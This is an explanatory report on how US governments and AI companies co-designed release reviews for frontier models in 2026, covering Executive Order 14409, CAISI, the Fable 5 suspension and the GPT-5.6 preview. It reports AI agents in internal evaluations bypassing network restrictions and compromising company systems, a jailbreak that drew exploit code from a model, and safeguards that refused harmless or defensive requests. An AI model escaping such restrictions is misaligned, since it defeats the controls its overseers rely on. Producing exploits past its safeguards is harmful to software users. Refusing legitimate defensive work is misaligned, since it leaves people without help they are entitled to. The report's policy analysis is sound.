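# AI release reviews designed by governments together with AI companies, and who holds the companies to account

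## Release gates, and why governments write them with the companies

A release gate is a review that an artificial intelligence (AI) model must pass, or that a government expects it to pass, before its developer offers it to customers or the public. Governments have begun to set up release gates for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, and are writing the rules with the companies that build the models. In the United States, Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, directed agencies in June 2026 to design a voluntary review "with AI developers". When a government writes rules with the companies they will govern, the practice is called co-design. Aviation, medicine and finance have used co-design for decades, but it is new in AI, and it leaves open who holds the companies to account once they have helped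 write the rules.

Release gates are much older than AI. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal to license AI models roughly as the US licenses aircraft designs, describes the origin of the American gate for drugs. In 1937 the drug company S.E. Massengill shipped 633 crates of a liquid medicine that contained a poison used in antifreeze. The company had checked only the medicine's flavour, appearance and fragrance, and more than 100 people died. A 1938 law then required companies to submit evidence that a new drug was safe before they could sell it. Gates now range from voluntary reviews with non-binding results to the strictest kind, used for drugs and aircraft, where a company may not sell its product until the regulator approves it.

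### The decisions inside a gate

Whoever designs a release gate has to settle which models it covers, what the tests measure, who runs them, what result is good enough, who decides, who may appeal, who pays, and what becomes public. For example, suppose an invented company, Northlight, is about to train a model named Tern and hopes to sell it in the spring.

Northlight first needs to know whether the gate covers Tern. A law can set a threshold using something the company already knows, such as the amount of computation that training will take. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, set the line at 10²⁶ operations in a blueprint of August 2026. Northlight's own engineers and lawyers could then work out that Tern is covered, which the group considers an advantage because no official has to exercise judgement. But computing power is a crude measure of danger, and *Certified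 Safe* acknowledges, as a difficulty of its own plan, that such a threshold may fail to screen out harmless models. The alternative is to measure what the model can do. Under the June order, the Director of the National Security Agency decides whether a model is covered, based on a classified test of its hacking ability. This tests for the danger directly, but the outcome is harder for a developer to predict. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* argued that a developer should be able to tell before a training run ends whether its model will face review. Congress could also combine a broad definition in statute with a more technical one that an agency issues and keeps current, as the Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* explains. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of state and foreign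 rules, found that disagreements over definitions have often held up legislation.

Someone also has to choose the tests. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department office that tests AI models, concentrates on cyberattacks and on biological and chemical weapons. Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, would add threats from models that act on their own. If Tern's gate leaves out those threats, a tendency to evade its operators' controls will not count against Tern. Private firms also write some of the tests. In October 2026, the AI company Scale published a chemistry-risk benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule) through a partnership with CAISI, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

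Northlight could test Tern itself, hire a contractor, or hand Tern to a government laboratory. CAISI, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of models that were still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) therefore slightly overstates the case when it says that safety claims about AI still rest entirely on evaluations by the companies or by vendors they pick.

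Suppose Tern solves 38 per cent of the tasks in a test on making toxic chemicals. Somebody must set a pass mark before that score can inform a release decision. In a hypothetical from Thomas, a developer whose model scores high on a biological-risk benchmark must run further tests, and only inadequate results on those lead to more safety work or a blocked release. Another approach is for developers to write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) still lists how to justify release decisions among the field's unsolved problems. The decision also need not be yes or no, since Northlight might release Tern in stages or keep it on its own servers.

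The power to test a model is separate from the power to decide whether it is released. In June 2026, OpenAI proposed requiring CAISI to evaluate frontier models before release, but CAISI could not block one, and a developer could go ahead if the evaluation missed its deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* pointed out that such a gate binds only in proportion to CAISI's capacity. Under *Certified Safe*, developers would legally need the regulator's consent to release a model. Americans for Responsible Innovation would let outside firms help with the checking but allow only government to impose binding consequences. At present, Northlight would decide whether to release Tern even if CAISI found it dangerous, and *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) concludes that at most laboratories an outsider can ask, warn or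 publish but cannot stop anything.

If a regulator can refuse Tern, there also needs to be a way to appeal. US brokerage firms can appeal sanctions to their industry body, then to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), then to federal court. Whoever designs the review must also decide whether anybody can appeal against a pass, such as a hospital that fears attacks by Tern's users, and where the tester's money comes from. Fees on developers would let the tester pay market wages, which government salary rules prevent, but would make its budget depend on the firms it tests. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest a middle course between publishing everything and publishing nothing, in which a supervisor reads the complete record and the public learns who was responsible for the decision, whether anyone challenged it beforehand and what happened afterwards.

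### What governments lack

CAISI began as the US AI Safety Institute under President Biden. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as CAISI in June 2025, according to NIST. In September 2026 President Trump ordered agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence" (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). The office became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), though some official notices still say CAISI. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page, its mandate is to serve as industry's main point of contact for testing, make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations. The same office that examines the companies' models also has the task of guarding against "burdensome and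 unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments.

CAISI is small. Its budget is $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). One director lost the job within days of his hiring in April 2026, his replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of the parent institute has filled in since. In October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited the news site The Information. Some critics fear that the White House could alter or mute findings to please the industry, while others think that closeness to the president might bring the office more money. In August, Congress asked why CAISI's reports on how safely AI systems perform had ceased.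 ABC News also reported that CAISI had stopped publishing its research, which seems too sweeping, since NIST lists a notice on a Chinese model released in August and a new draft guide.

The most expensive AI models already cost more than $100 million to train in 2024, ten times CAISI's annual allocation of $10 million. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate that Anthropic alone signed computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. An evaluator needs far less hardware than a developer, but long test runs on a large model still cost money, and CAISI's allocation also has to cover salaries.

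More money would not give governments access to unreleased models. CAISI sees these models because their owners agree to show them, under arrangements like those it signed in May 2026 with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Developers often supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can see what a model can do when it does not refuse. Only the company that holds an unreleased model can provide such a version.

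Access to the model would not tell the testers everything either. Thomas notes that details of training data, training techniques and internal safety tests are either proprietary or known only to the people who did the work, and that government hiring rules make it hard to recruit those people. But insiders miss things too. Between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal evaluations got around network restrictions and compromised parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, another AI company. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that OpenAI's engineers noticed some of the traffic in May but understood what it meant only after an audit in July.

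These shortages explain why officials need the companies' information, but a legislature could compel disclosure and still write the rules itself. Two other pressures lead governments to write the rules with the companies. First, models change quickly, so a requirement that suits this year's models may fit next year's badly, and the people who see the change first work at the laboratories. Second, without a statute that lets it order a company to submit its model, an agency has to offer terms the company will accept.

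### Forms of shared governance

Arrangements differ in how much they leave to the companies. Roughly from least to most, the main forms are:

1. Consultation. An agency writes a draft, invites comments and makes up its own mind. NIST is taking public comments until 22 February 2027 on a draft guide to measuring "uplift", the extra help that a model gives to somebody attempting a task.
2. Negotiated voluntary agreements. The two sides settle terms and either can walk away, so the company has a veto. CAISI's testing agreements are of this kind.
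3. Jointly drafted codes. A public body brings companies and others together to write detailed commitments, which then serve as a way to comply with a law. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is the leading case.
4. Company-written plans that the state enforces. Each developer writes its own safety framework and faces penalties if it breaks it. California and New York have taken this path.
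5. Delegated testing. The regulator lets the company, or people it pays, carry out checks that the law requires, as US aircraft manufacturers do.
6. Self-regulatory organisations. A private body, which its members usually fund, makes and enforces the rules for an industry under a government agency's supervision. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) does this for US brokerage firms, under the SEC.

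The order is debatable. An aircraft maker that inspects its own wing checks it against a government standard, while an AI developer in California has a large say in what it promises. A self-regulatory organisation also gives power to an industry more than to any one firm. At FINRA, for example, most directors must come from outside the industry, and the SEC can reject its rules.

Real schemes also mix the forms. In the *Certified Safe* plan, the regulator and the developer write a document together while the model is in training. The regulator lists the requirements, and the developer proposes an experiment to satisfy each one. For Tern, the regulator might write that the model must not enable a novice to make a nerve agent, and Northlight would suggest how many novices to recruit, how long to give them and what counts as success. A company with modest influence over a rule's wording can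 therefore have a great deal of influence over whether its model passes.

### Capture, consultation and lobbying

The economist George Stigler made the classic argument for suspecting such arrangements in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). An industry has good reason to want regulation, because the state can keep rivals out of a market and hold up prices. Stigler argued that the industry usually acquires the regulation and that it works mainly for the industry's benefit. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), Daniel Carpenter and David Moss defined regulatory capture more narrowly, as an industry, by its own intent and action, consistently or repeatedly steering regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. A single bad decision or a rule that happens to suit the industry does not meet that definition.

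Consultation and lobbying can lead to capture, but they are not capture in themselves. Lobbying is an attempt to persuade, which officials may resist, and sometimes the lobbyist is right. Suppose Northlight shows officials that a chemistry test marks correct safety advice as dangerous, and they check the data and fix the test. Northlight benefits, and so does everyone else who relies on the result. Now suppose Northlight privately persuades officials to set the pass mark just above Tern's score, and no one else ever learns why. That is undue influence, which comes from position, money or privileged access rather than from reasons that others can inspect and answer. It becomes capture if it forms a pattern that works against the public.

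In response to worries about capture, Thomas argues that every form of regulation carries this risk, and that a formal process with public comment would replace the opaque lobbying through which technology companies already shape AI policy. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the present arrangements are free of improper influence. But Thomas assumes that the private lobbying would stop once the formal process began, when companies that take part in the process could still lobby ministers privately. For any release gate that a government writes with the companies, it must therefore be clear when a company's influence over the design becomes undue and what checks that influence.

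## The June 2026 US executive order and the first releases it affected

American officials were testing unreleased AI models well before the June order. OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements with CAISI's predecessor from August 2024. CAISI later renegotiated both to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. It announced the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. The agreements cover tests before and after release. NIST says they also allow for work in classified settings, and that evaluators from other agencies take part through a task force on AI and national security. If a test reveals a problem, the company decides what to do about it, since NIST mentions only "voluntary product improvements".

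By 11 May the link to the Commerce Department's announcement of the new agreements was dead, and it later redirected visitors to CAISI's site, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). NIST's copy remained online.

By then the White House was planning something more formal. Anthropic had built a model called Mythos that was so good at finding software weaknesses that the company kept it from the public and shared it with selected organisations through Project Glasswing. Officials considered an order creating a working group of technology executives and officials to design a review of new models, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026), which credited the New York Times. The White House briefed executives from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on early plans in late April. The companies saw cooperation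 as a way to avoid harsher measures.

Anthropic wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on 30 June, that it had worked closely with the government for ten weeks as officials developed the approach in the order. By that account, the work began around 21 April, six weeks before the President signed. CNN's *Trump signs executive order asking for access to new AI models* reported that the major AI companies engaged directly with the White House on the order. Anthropic was among them even though the Pentagon had blacklisted it as a "supply chain risk" after a dispute over military uses of its models. The companies therefore had a role in both the order and the framework that it directed agencies to design with them.

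### What section 3 provides

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. Section 3, on frontier models, gives three officials 60 days to set up a review: the Treasury Secretary and the directors of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles signals intelligence, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian networks. They must consult several White House officials and the Commerce Department. The order does not mention CAISI.

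The three officials must first develop a classified benchmark of models' "advanced cyber capabilities". The NSA Director then sets the threshold above which a model counts as a covered frontier model. Officials may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but they don't have to publish anything. The law firm Ropes & Gray warned its clients that the public would have no chance to comment on the criteria, although it usually can when federal agencies set standards.

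The officials must also "design a voluntary framework with AI developers". Section 3 names no other outside party to the design. Operators of critical infrastructure, such as banks and hospitals, do have a place in section 2 of the order, in a clearinghouse for finding and patching software flaws, but they have none in designing the review that is meant to protect them. The framework has to let a developer do three things:

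1. Ask the government whether a model under development is a covered frontier model.
2. Give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release it to "other trusted partners", with protections for confidentiality and intellectual property.
3. Work with the government to choose the trusted partners that will get early access, so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

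Under the order, the 30 days are counted back from the model's release to trusted partners, which may come before its public release, though press reports often described them as a period before public release. The process starts only if the developer asks for it, and because 30 days is a maximum with no minimum, a developer could comply by handing over its model for only two days.

Section 3 omits much of what a release gate has to settle. It contains no pass mark, no consequence for a bad result, and no rule on how long a model must stay with trusted partners before everyone else may use it. The choice of partners matters commercially as well as for security. Ropes & Gray noted that this choice could create a tiered market in which some companies get the most capable models before their competitors, and the government and the developer would decide together which companies those are.

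Section 3 ends with a disclaimer that nothing in it "shall be construed to authorize" a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing AI models. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a fact sheet issued with the order, gave this clause its own bullet point and described the President as working "hand-in-hand with American industry". The clause only stops officials from citing section 3 as their authority for a licence. It does not remove their powers under other laws, which section 5 expressly preserves, and the Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

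### From 90 days to 30

Trump was due to sign an earlier version on 21 May, in front of invited technology executives, but cancelled the signing a few hours beforehand. Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* printed a leaked copy in full, and little changed between that draft and the signed order. The draft already contained the classified benchmark, the NSA's threshold, the words "with AI developers" and the clause on licensing. BGR, a Washington lobbying firm, found two notable differences. The draft allowed the government up to 90 days of access, while the signed order allows up to 30. The signed order also added the Commerce Secretary to the list of officials to consult, whereas the draft had named the head of NIST without the Secretary.

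Industry officials had asked the White House to cut the 90 days to 14, according to three people familiar with the discussions cited in *Trump yanked AI order after David Sacks raised industry concerns*, a Politico report by Cai, Haslett and Wendler (2026). CNN's industry sources also said that many AI companies preferred a shorter review because models were developing so fast. Neither report names a company that made the request.

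The person most clearly responsible for the change is David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had stepped down as Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency in late March. Sacks took part in a review of the draft in the week of the planned signing, and officials believed he would support it. He began raising concerns on Wednesday night, then called the President on Thursday morning without telling White House staff. According to Cai and colleagues, Sacks argued that companies were already cooperating, that federal review would slow them down in the race with China, and that a voluntary system might later become mandatory.

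The part that the heads of AI companies played that night is less clear. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reported that Elon Musk of xAI and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta spoke with Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. Musk denied influencing the decision and said that Trump spoke to him only after declining to sign. Meta said the same of Zuckerberg, according to an AFP report in The Standard's *Who killed Trump's AI order*. Four people told Politico that the delay was partly because several chief executives could not attend at short notice.

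Other companies wanted the order. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both indicated that they favoured voluntary vetting. After the cancellation, executives at several of the largest firms told the administration that it could not put off an order for ever, according to WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*. White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross revived the text. Sacks joined the decisive meeting on 1 June by phone, and Trump approved the order that night because he felt there was enough industry support for a 30-day window.

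Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) cites a source who credited Sacks with securing the 30 days and keeping the framework voluntary when others wanted it mandatory. The article also reports that Sacks and Ryan Baasch, deputy director of the National Economic Council, pushed for the clause on licensing. If so, they had succeeded before the cancellation, because the May draft contains the same clause word for word.

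Nearly all of this rests on anonymous sources. Sacks's public comment is better evidence of the change's purpose. He called the shorter period a "game changer" because it let the laboratories comply without delaying new models, according to MLex's *White House advisor Sacks calls 30-day review period 'game changer'* (2026). The maximum length of the review thus followed from the companies' release schedules. Thirty days may well be enough, but nobody seems to have based the figure on advice from the testers. None of these accounts includes an estimate, from CAISI or anyone else, of how long it takes to test a model properly.

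Sacks also wrote that participants in the discussions had agreed to apply the order only to models with a "meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities", such as Mythos, and not to incremental versions of existing models. NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* quoted the post. The order's text does not include this limit, and Section 3 leaves the threshold to the NSA Director. Outsiders had to learn from social media how officials meant to read the order, which a developer in those meetings would already have known.

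Industry may also have gotten what it wanted on the role of the intelligence agencies. One of Politico's sources said that industry officials wanted those agencies to lead the reviews, and the draft gave the NSA the final say on which models were covered. The Commerce Department had wanted CAISI to keep the lead, according to Kahn. But the intelligence agencies were also seeking the lead, so the companies' wishes may have made no difference.

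BGR's Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President Vance, called the signed order only a "minor win" for the technology industry. The government still sets the threshold, and the fear remains that a voluntary system will become mandatory. This is a fair reading of the text, and it counts against any claim that the companies dictated the order. They got the period cut to a third of its original length, but not to the two weeks some had asked for, and they disagreed about whether to have an order.

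### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released two models on 9 June, a week after the signing. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 was the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, and only a small number of Glasswing partners could use it, for defensive work.

At 5.21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter ordering it to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including those on its own staff. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the letter as an export control directive that gave no specific details of the security concern. An official confirmed to Bloomberg that the Commerce Department had sent it (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). Export controls restrict what may be sent or shown to foreigners, even those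 living in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

The concern was a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. Researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner, had found prompts that led Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic tested other models on the same material. Three less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit code. If those tests are right, the jailbreak only gave attackers what was already available from other models. However, Anthropic ran the tests itself, and the government did not publish its side of the case.

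Anthropic had cooperated as companies are expected to under a voluntary system. For weeks before Fable 5's launch, it worked with the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers to attack the model's safeguards. They spent thousands of hours in total, and none of them found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities at once. The US government stopped the model anyway, three days after release, because of a narrower finding from another company.

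The restrictions lasted 18 days. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers, and reported that it blocked Amazon's technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also refused more harmless coding requests. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, in Anthropic's words, agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". On 26 June the government allowed certain US organisations to use Mythos 5 again. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes a letter of 30 June in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the company that a licence was "no longer required" to export either model. Fable 5 went back on sale on 1 July.

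When Anthropic announced the models' return, it also promised the government more support than before. It would provide earlier access to models and their safeguards, lend technical staff to work with government evaluators, set up teams for the government's research priorities and supply "a significant compute allocation" for government testing. Anthropic described these as a mix of existing work and new proposals, and did not call them conditions of the release. This support would help with CAISI's shortages of staff and hardware, but it would also make the testers rely on a company whose models they test.

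The episode also led Anthropic to begin drafting a standard for jailbreak severity with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. Anthropic argued that governments had no agreed way to decide when a jailbreak was serious enough to act on. The draft scores a jailbreak on how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone can turn it into an attack and how easy it is to find. These are sensible things to measure. But on Anthropic's account of the facts, the Amazon finding would score very low on the first measure, so Anthropic was proposing a scale that would rate its own case as minor, just after losing a product for 18 days. The scale may still be sound, but somebody other than the companies should check it before officials rely on it.

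### The limited preview of GPT-5.6

In late June, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the White House science office asked OpenAI to limit its forthcoming model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of government-approved partners before any wider release. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, the US government had never before asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed the model with Lutnick on 24 June. A source said Lutnick wanted to be sure that all relevant parts of the government had "tested and approved" it.

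The preview opened on 26 June with about 20 partners, a figure that The Stack's *OpenAI releases our strongest model yet* took from Bloomberg. Accounts differ on how the partners were chosen. OpenAI's announcement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), called them partners "whose participation has been shared with the government", which sounds like a notification. The Next Web (2026), also citing Bloomberg, reported that the government approved access customer by customer. OpenAI gave Fortune an account somewhere between the two, saying that it shared names and the government gave feedback (Roytburg and Nolan, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, 2026). If OpenAI would not add a customer that officials had objected to, feedback and approval differ mostly in wording.

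CAISI then carried out further tests. OpenAI sent technical experts who stayed in Washington to answer questions, a source told Axios (*Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*). Having them there is useful because evaluators can easily underrate a model if they set it up badly, and the people who built it can spot the mistake. But they can also argue against an unwelcome result before anyone writes it down. An outsider would need a record of those conversations to know which had happened.

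On 7 July the source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI approval to go ahead. The company announced that night that all three versions of GPT-5.6 would become generally available on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

A White House official disputed the phrase "green light", saying that "No such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release a model and how widely. That fits the text of the order. But a week earlier, Lutnick had written on X that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", as CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* reported. His account fits what happened to Anthropic.

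The preview also differed from the procedure in section 3. The order gives the government access to a model before trusted partners get it, but contains no provision for delaying public release once those partners have it. OpenAI accepted such a delay. Officials asked for it before the framework was written, with more than a month of the 60 days left.

### OpenAI's objection and its part in the framework

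OpenAI complied but wrote that government control over access should not become "the long-term default". It said the process kept the best tools from users, developers, businesses, cyber defenders and partners abroad who needed them. It agreed because it thought a short preview was the strongest path to broad availability within weeks, while it worked with the administration on the framework under the order and on "a repeatable process for future model releases".

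The argument that delays hurt defenders has some merit. OpenAI judged GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest version, to be better at finding and fixing flaws than at carrying out complete attacks. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, the model found bugs and some building blocks of an exploit but did not produce a full working attack on its own. A hospital that has to wait two weeks for access cannot use the model during that time to find holes in its own systems. But the tests and the danger threshold were both OpenAI's, and the company acknowledged that benchmarks cannot capture every way people might use a model or combine it with other tools. A release could therefore help attackers more than the developer expected, which would also harm defenders.

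A company can reasonably oppose case-by-case approval, in which officials go through its customer list, and still help write a standing procedure so that it knows in advance what a review will involve. Altman made a similar point in a memo to employees, writing that OpenAI would work with the government "and others in industry" on a more sustainable approach. In the same month, OpenAI proposed a permanent system of mandatory federal evaluation. Nothing in its public statements suggests that it asked for an easier test.

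Between 26 June and 7 July, OpenAI needed the administration's goodwill to sell its most valuable new product while it was helping the administration develop the rules for reviewing its later products. Officials also needed things from OpenAI, including access to the model, expert help with the tests and a large company's support for a framework that relied on voluntary participation. The worry is that either side could get what it wanted immediately by conceding a term in the permanent rules. OpenAI might obtain a short review with a forgiving threshold, or officials might obtain a lasting say over who may buy a model, which a legislature might never have granted. In both cases, other people would bear the consequences and would have trouble finding out about the trade.

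"Repeatable" also doesn't specify the process. It could mean a test with published criteria and a deadline, or a private routine in which a company sends a list of names and waits for a call. OpenAI's announcement mentions only OpenAI and the administration as working on the process, while Altman's memo adds the rest of the industry. Anthropic, which had suffered more, asked more specifically for a statutory process that would let the government block unsafe releases. It wanted that process to be "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", with rules that applied equally to all frontier developers. Both companies were working with the government on the same framework, so they differed more in the outcome they called for than in what they were doing.

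### What "voluntary" meant in practice

A developer could ignore all of section 3 without legal penalty. Senator Bernie Sanders dismissed the order for that reason, calling it "voluntary" and saying it did almost nothing to protect Americans. But Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, wrote of a "continuing fiction of 'voluntarism'" and expected officials to use such open-ended orders to extend their control over AI. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) quoted both men on the day of the signing. Events over the next five weeks supported Thierer more than Sanders, at least on whether companies could refuse.

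Anthropic had to comply in June because the directive was a legal order. OpenAI could have refused the request it received, and Roytburg and Nolan noted that it described its own case as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's. But the request came about two weeks after Anthropic, its closest competitor, had lost two models overnight, and Lutnick, whose department had sent the Anthropic directive, was asking about GPT-5.6 in person. Fear of a similar directive cannot fully explain OpenAI's cooperation, because Axios' source said the company had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic received its order. Still, a company in that position would have to consider what might happen if it refused.

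In the spring, before the order, the White House stopped Anthropic from giving more companies access to the original Mythos, according to press reports that Kahn cited. He called this "a kind of ad hoc licensing process" for a single model. Officials did not apply the same scrutiny to OpenAI's programme for GPT-5.5, although tests by OpenAI and by Britain's AI Security Institute found that model almost as capable as Mythos. There may have been a good reason for the difference, but without published criteria outsiders could not tell, and the companies themselves might not have known.

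Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, described the result as an "informal" licensing regime with no consistent rules and no firm limits on state power. Critics quoted by Roytburg and Nolan warned that such a system lets the government favour some companies and gives the others no way to appeal. Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration at the Commerce Department under George W. Bush, called it "ad hoc, transactional policymaking". He compared it unfavourably with the Biden administration's proposed rules, which he had thought flawed and too complex but at least predictable.

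Sacks had warned Trump in May that voluntary vetting would work as a licence in practice. He was right that companies would end up waiting for officials' consent, but this happened before the framework he was worried about existed. Export control law and requests from senior officials made the companies wait, and neither depended on section 3. Cutting the government's access from 90 days to 30 therefore did not help Anthropic or OpenAI in June. Published criteria might have helped both companies more than a shorter access period, because they could have cited the criteria when officials asked for something else.

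Agencies completed the framework in August, after Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 were already on general sale. Even if it had been finished earlier, it would have been hard to enforce, because Section 5 of the order rules out any right that a person or company could enforce against the government in court. A developer could not use the order to hold officials to the 30 days, nor could a bank use it to demand a stricter review.

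## The unpublished US review framework, the September commitments and the task force

On 3 August 2026 a White House official told reporters that the framework for reviewing frontier models "was complete by the deadline" of 1 August. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that the official would not say what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. The benchmark and the threshold for a covered frontier model are classified, but the June order does not classify the framework. The official said that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". A day later, Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only companies in the process would get the details.

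### The companies that saw it

The White House has not said who wrote the text. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google gave feedback on a draft before the deadline. On 4 August, White House staff went through the framework with a larger group. Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and various smaller companies attended, according to Forlini (2026) in *White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*.

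*Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reported instead that smaller and open-source developers were generally excluded. Both accounts may be right if the White House invited only a few small firms, but there is no public list of attendees to check.

A company that comments on a draft has more influence than one that hears about the finished text. If the framework was final by 4 August, as the White House said, only three laboratories are known to have had a chance to change it. Forlini was less sure that it was final, and people at the meeting suggested holding another event, so the other companies may have had some say too. The draft and the comments on it are secret, so outsiders cannot tell what any company asked for or whether it got it.

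### The reported contents

Most of what is known about the framework comes from people with knowledge of the 4 August meetings who spoke to Axios for *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026). By their account, a covered frontier model is a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. A closed-source model's developer keeps the weights, the numbers that training produces, private. The framework does not clearly define "state of the art" or a national security risk.

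The reported definition covers more risks than the order's test of hacking ability, because national security risks could include help with biological weapons. Unlike the order's test, it leaves out open models, which anyone can download. The framework reportedly says that nothing in it should be read as restricting open models after their release.

Excluding open models is hard to justify on safety grounds. Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 in June, but nobody can recall an open model once people have copies of it, so a check before release matters more for an open model than for an equally capable closed one. Officials may have considered open models less urgent because they have usually trailed the best closed ones. They may also have seen little point in a voluntary American review when many of the leading open models come from China. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who campaigns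 for open models, met Trump and Commerce Secretary Lutnick the week before the briefing, and Nvidia staff took part in the meetings. The timing does not show that Huang obtained the exclusion, and the White House has given no reason for it.

During the review of up to 30 days, the model would be kept in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who used it, and fewer employees would have access. Officials from several parts of the administration would take part, with no single office in charge. At the meetings, officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible. Testers would then avoid studying a version that will soon change, but they would report any problems when the developer has already planned its launch and has the least time to fix them.

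None of these accounts mentions a pass mark, a published result or a way to appeal.

### Letters from senators and from 28 organisations

Five Democratic senators (Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff, Mark Warner, Christopher Coons and Mark Kelly) wrote to six senior officials on the day the White House announced that the framework was complete. They supported action against dangerous models but objected to "opaque, case-by-case restrictions" (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026). They asked nine questions and wanted an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary.

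The senators asked what standards officials use to restrict a model, which laws they rely on, what part each agency plays, and whether independent experts could take part in the benchmarking. They also asked about remedies for a company, including notice, a chance to present technical evidence, deadlines, and reconsideration or appeal. With Anthropic's case in mind, they asked how officials would tell an isolated jailbreak from a capability that creates unacceptable risk.

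In their seventh question, the senators asked what legal authority officials have when they tell a developer, formally or informally, to change a model and mention an export control or another penalty if the developer refuses. They also asked how officials record such demands. Without a record, neither Congress nor a court could later tell whether a company had volunteered a change or given in to a threat.

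The senators' main argument was that customers who cannot predict whether they will keep access to an American model may choose a Chinese one instead. This is plausible, but their evidence is weak. They noted that one Chinese laboratory's share price roughly doubled after the suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which could have had other causes. They also pointed out that Hugging Face had to use a Chinese model to investigate the July attack because American models refused to help. Those refusals came from the models' own safeguards, and the senators could only suggest that laboratories were overcorrecting out of fear of the government.

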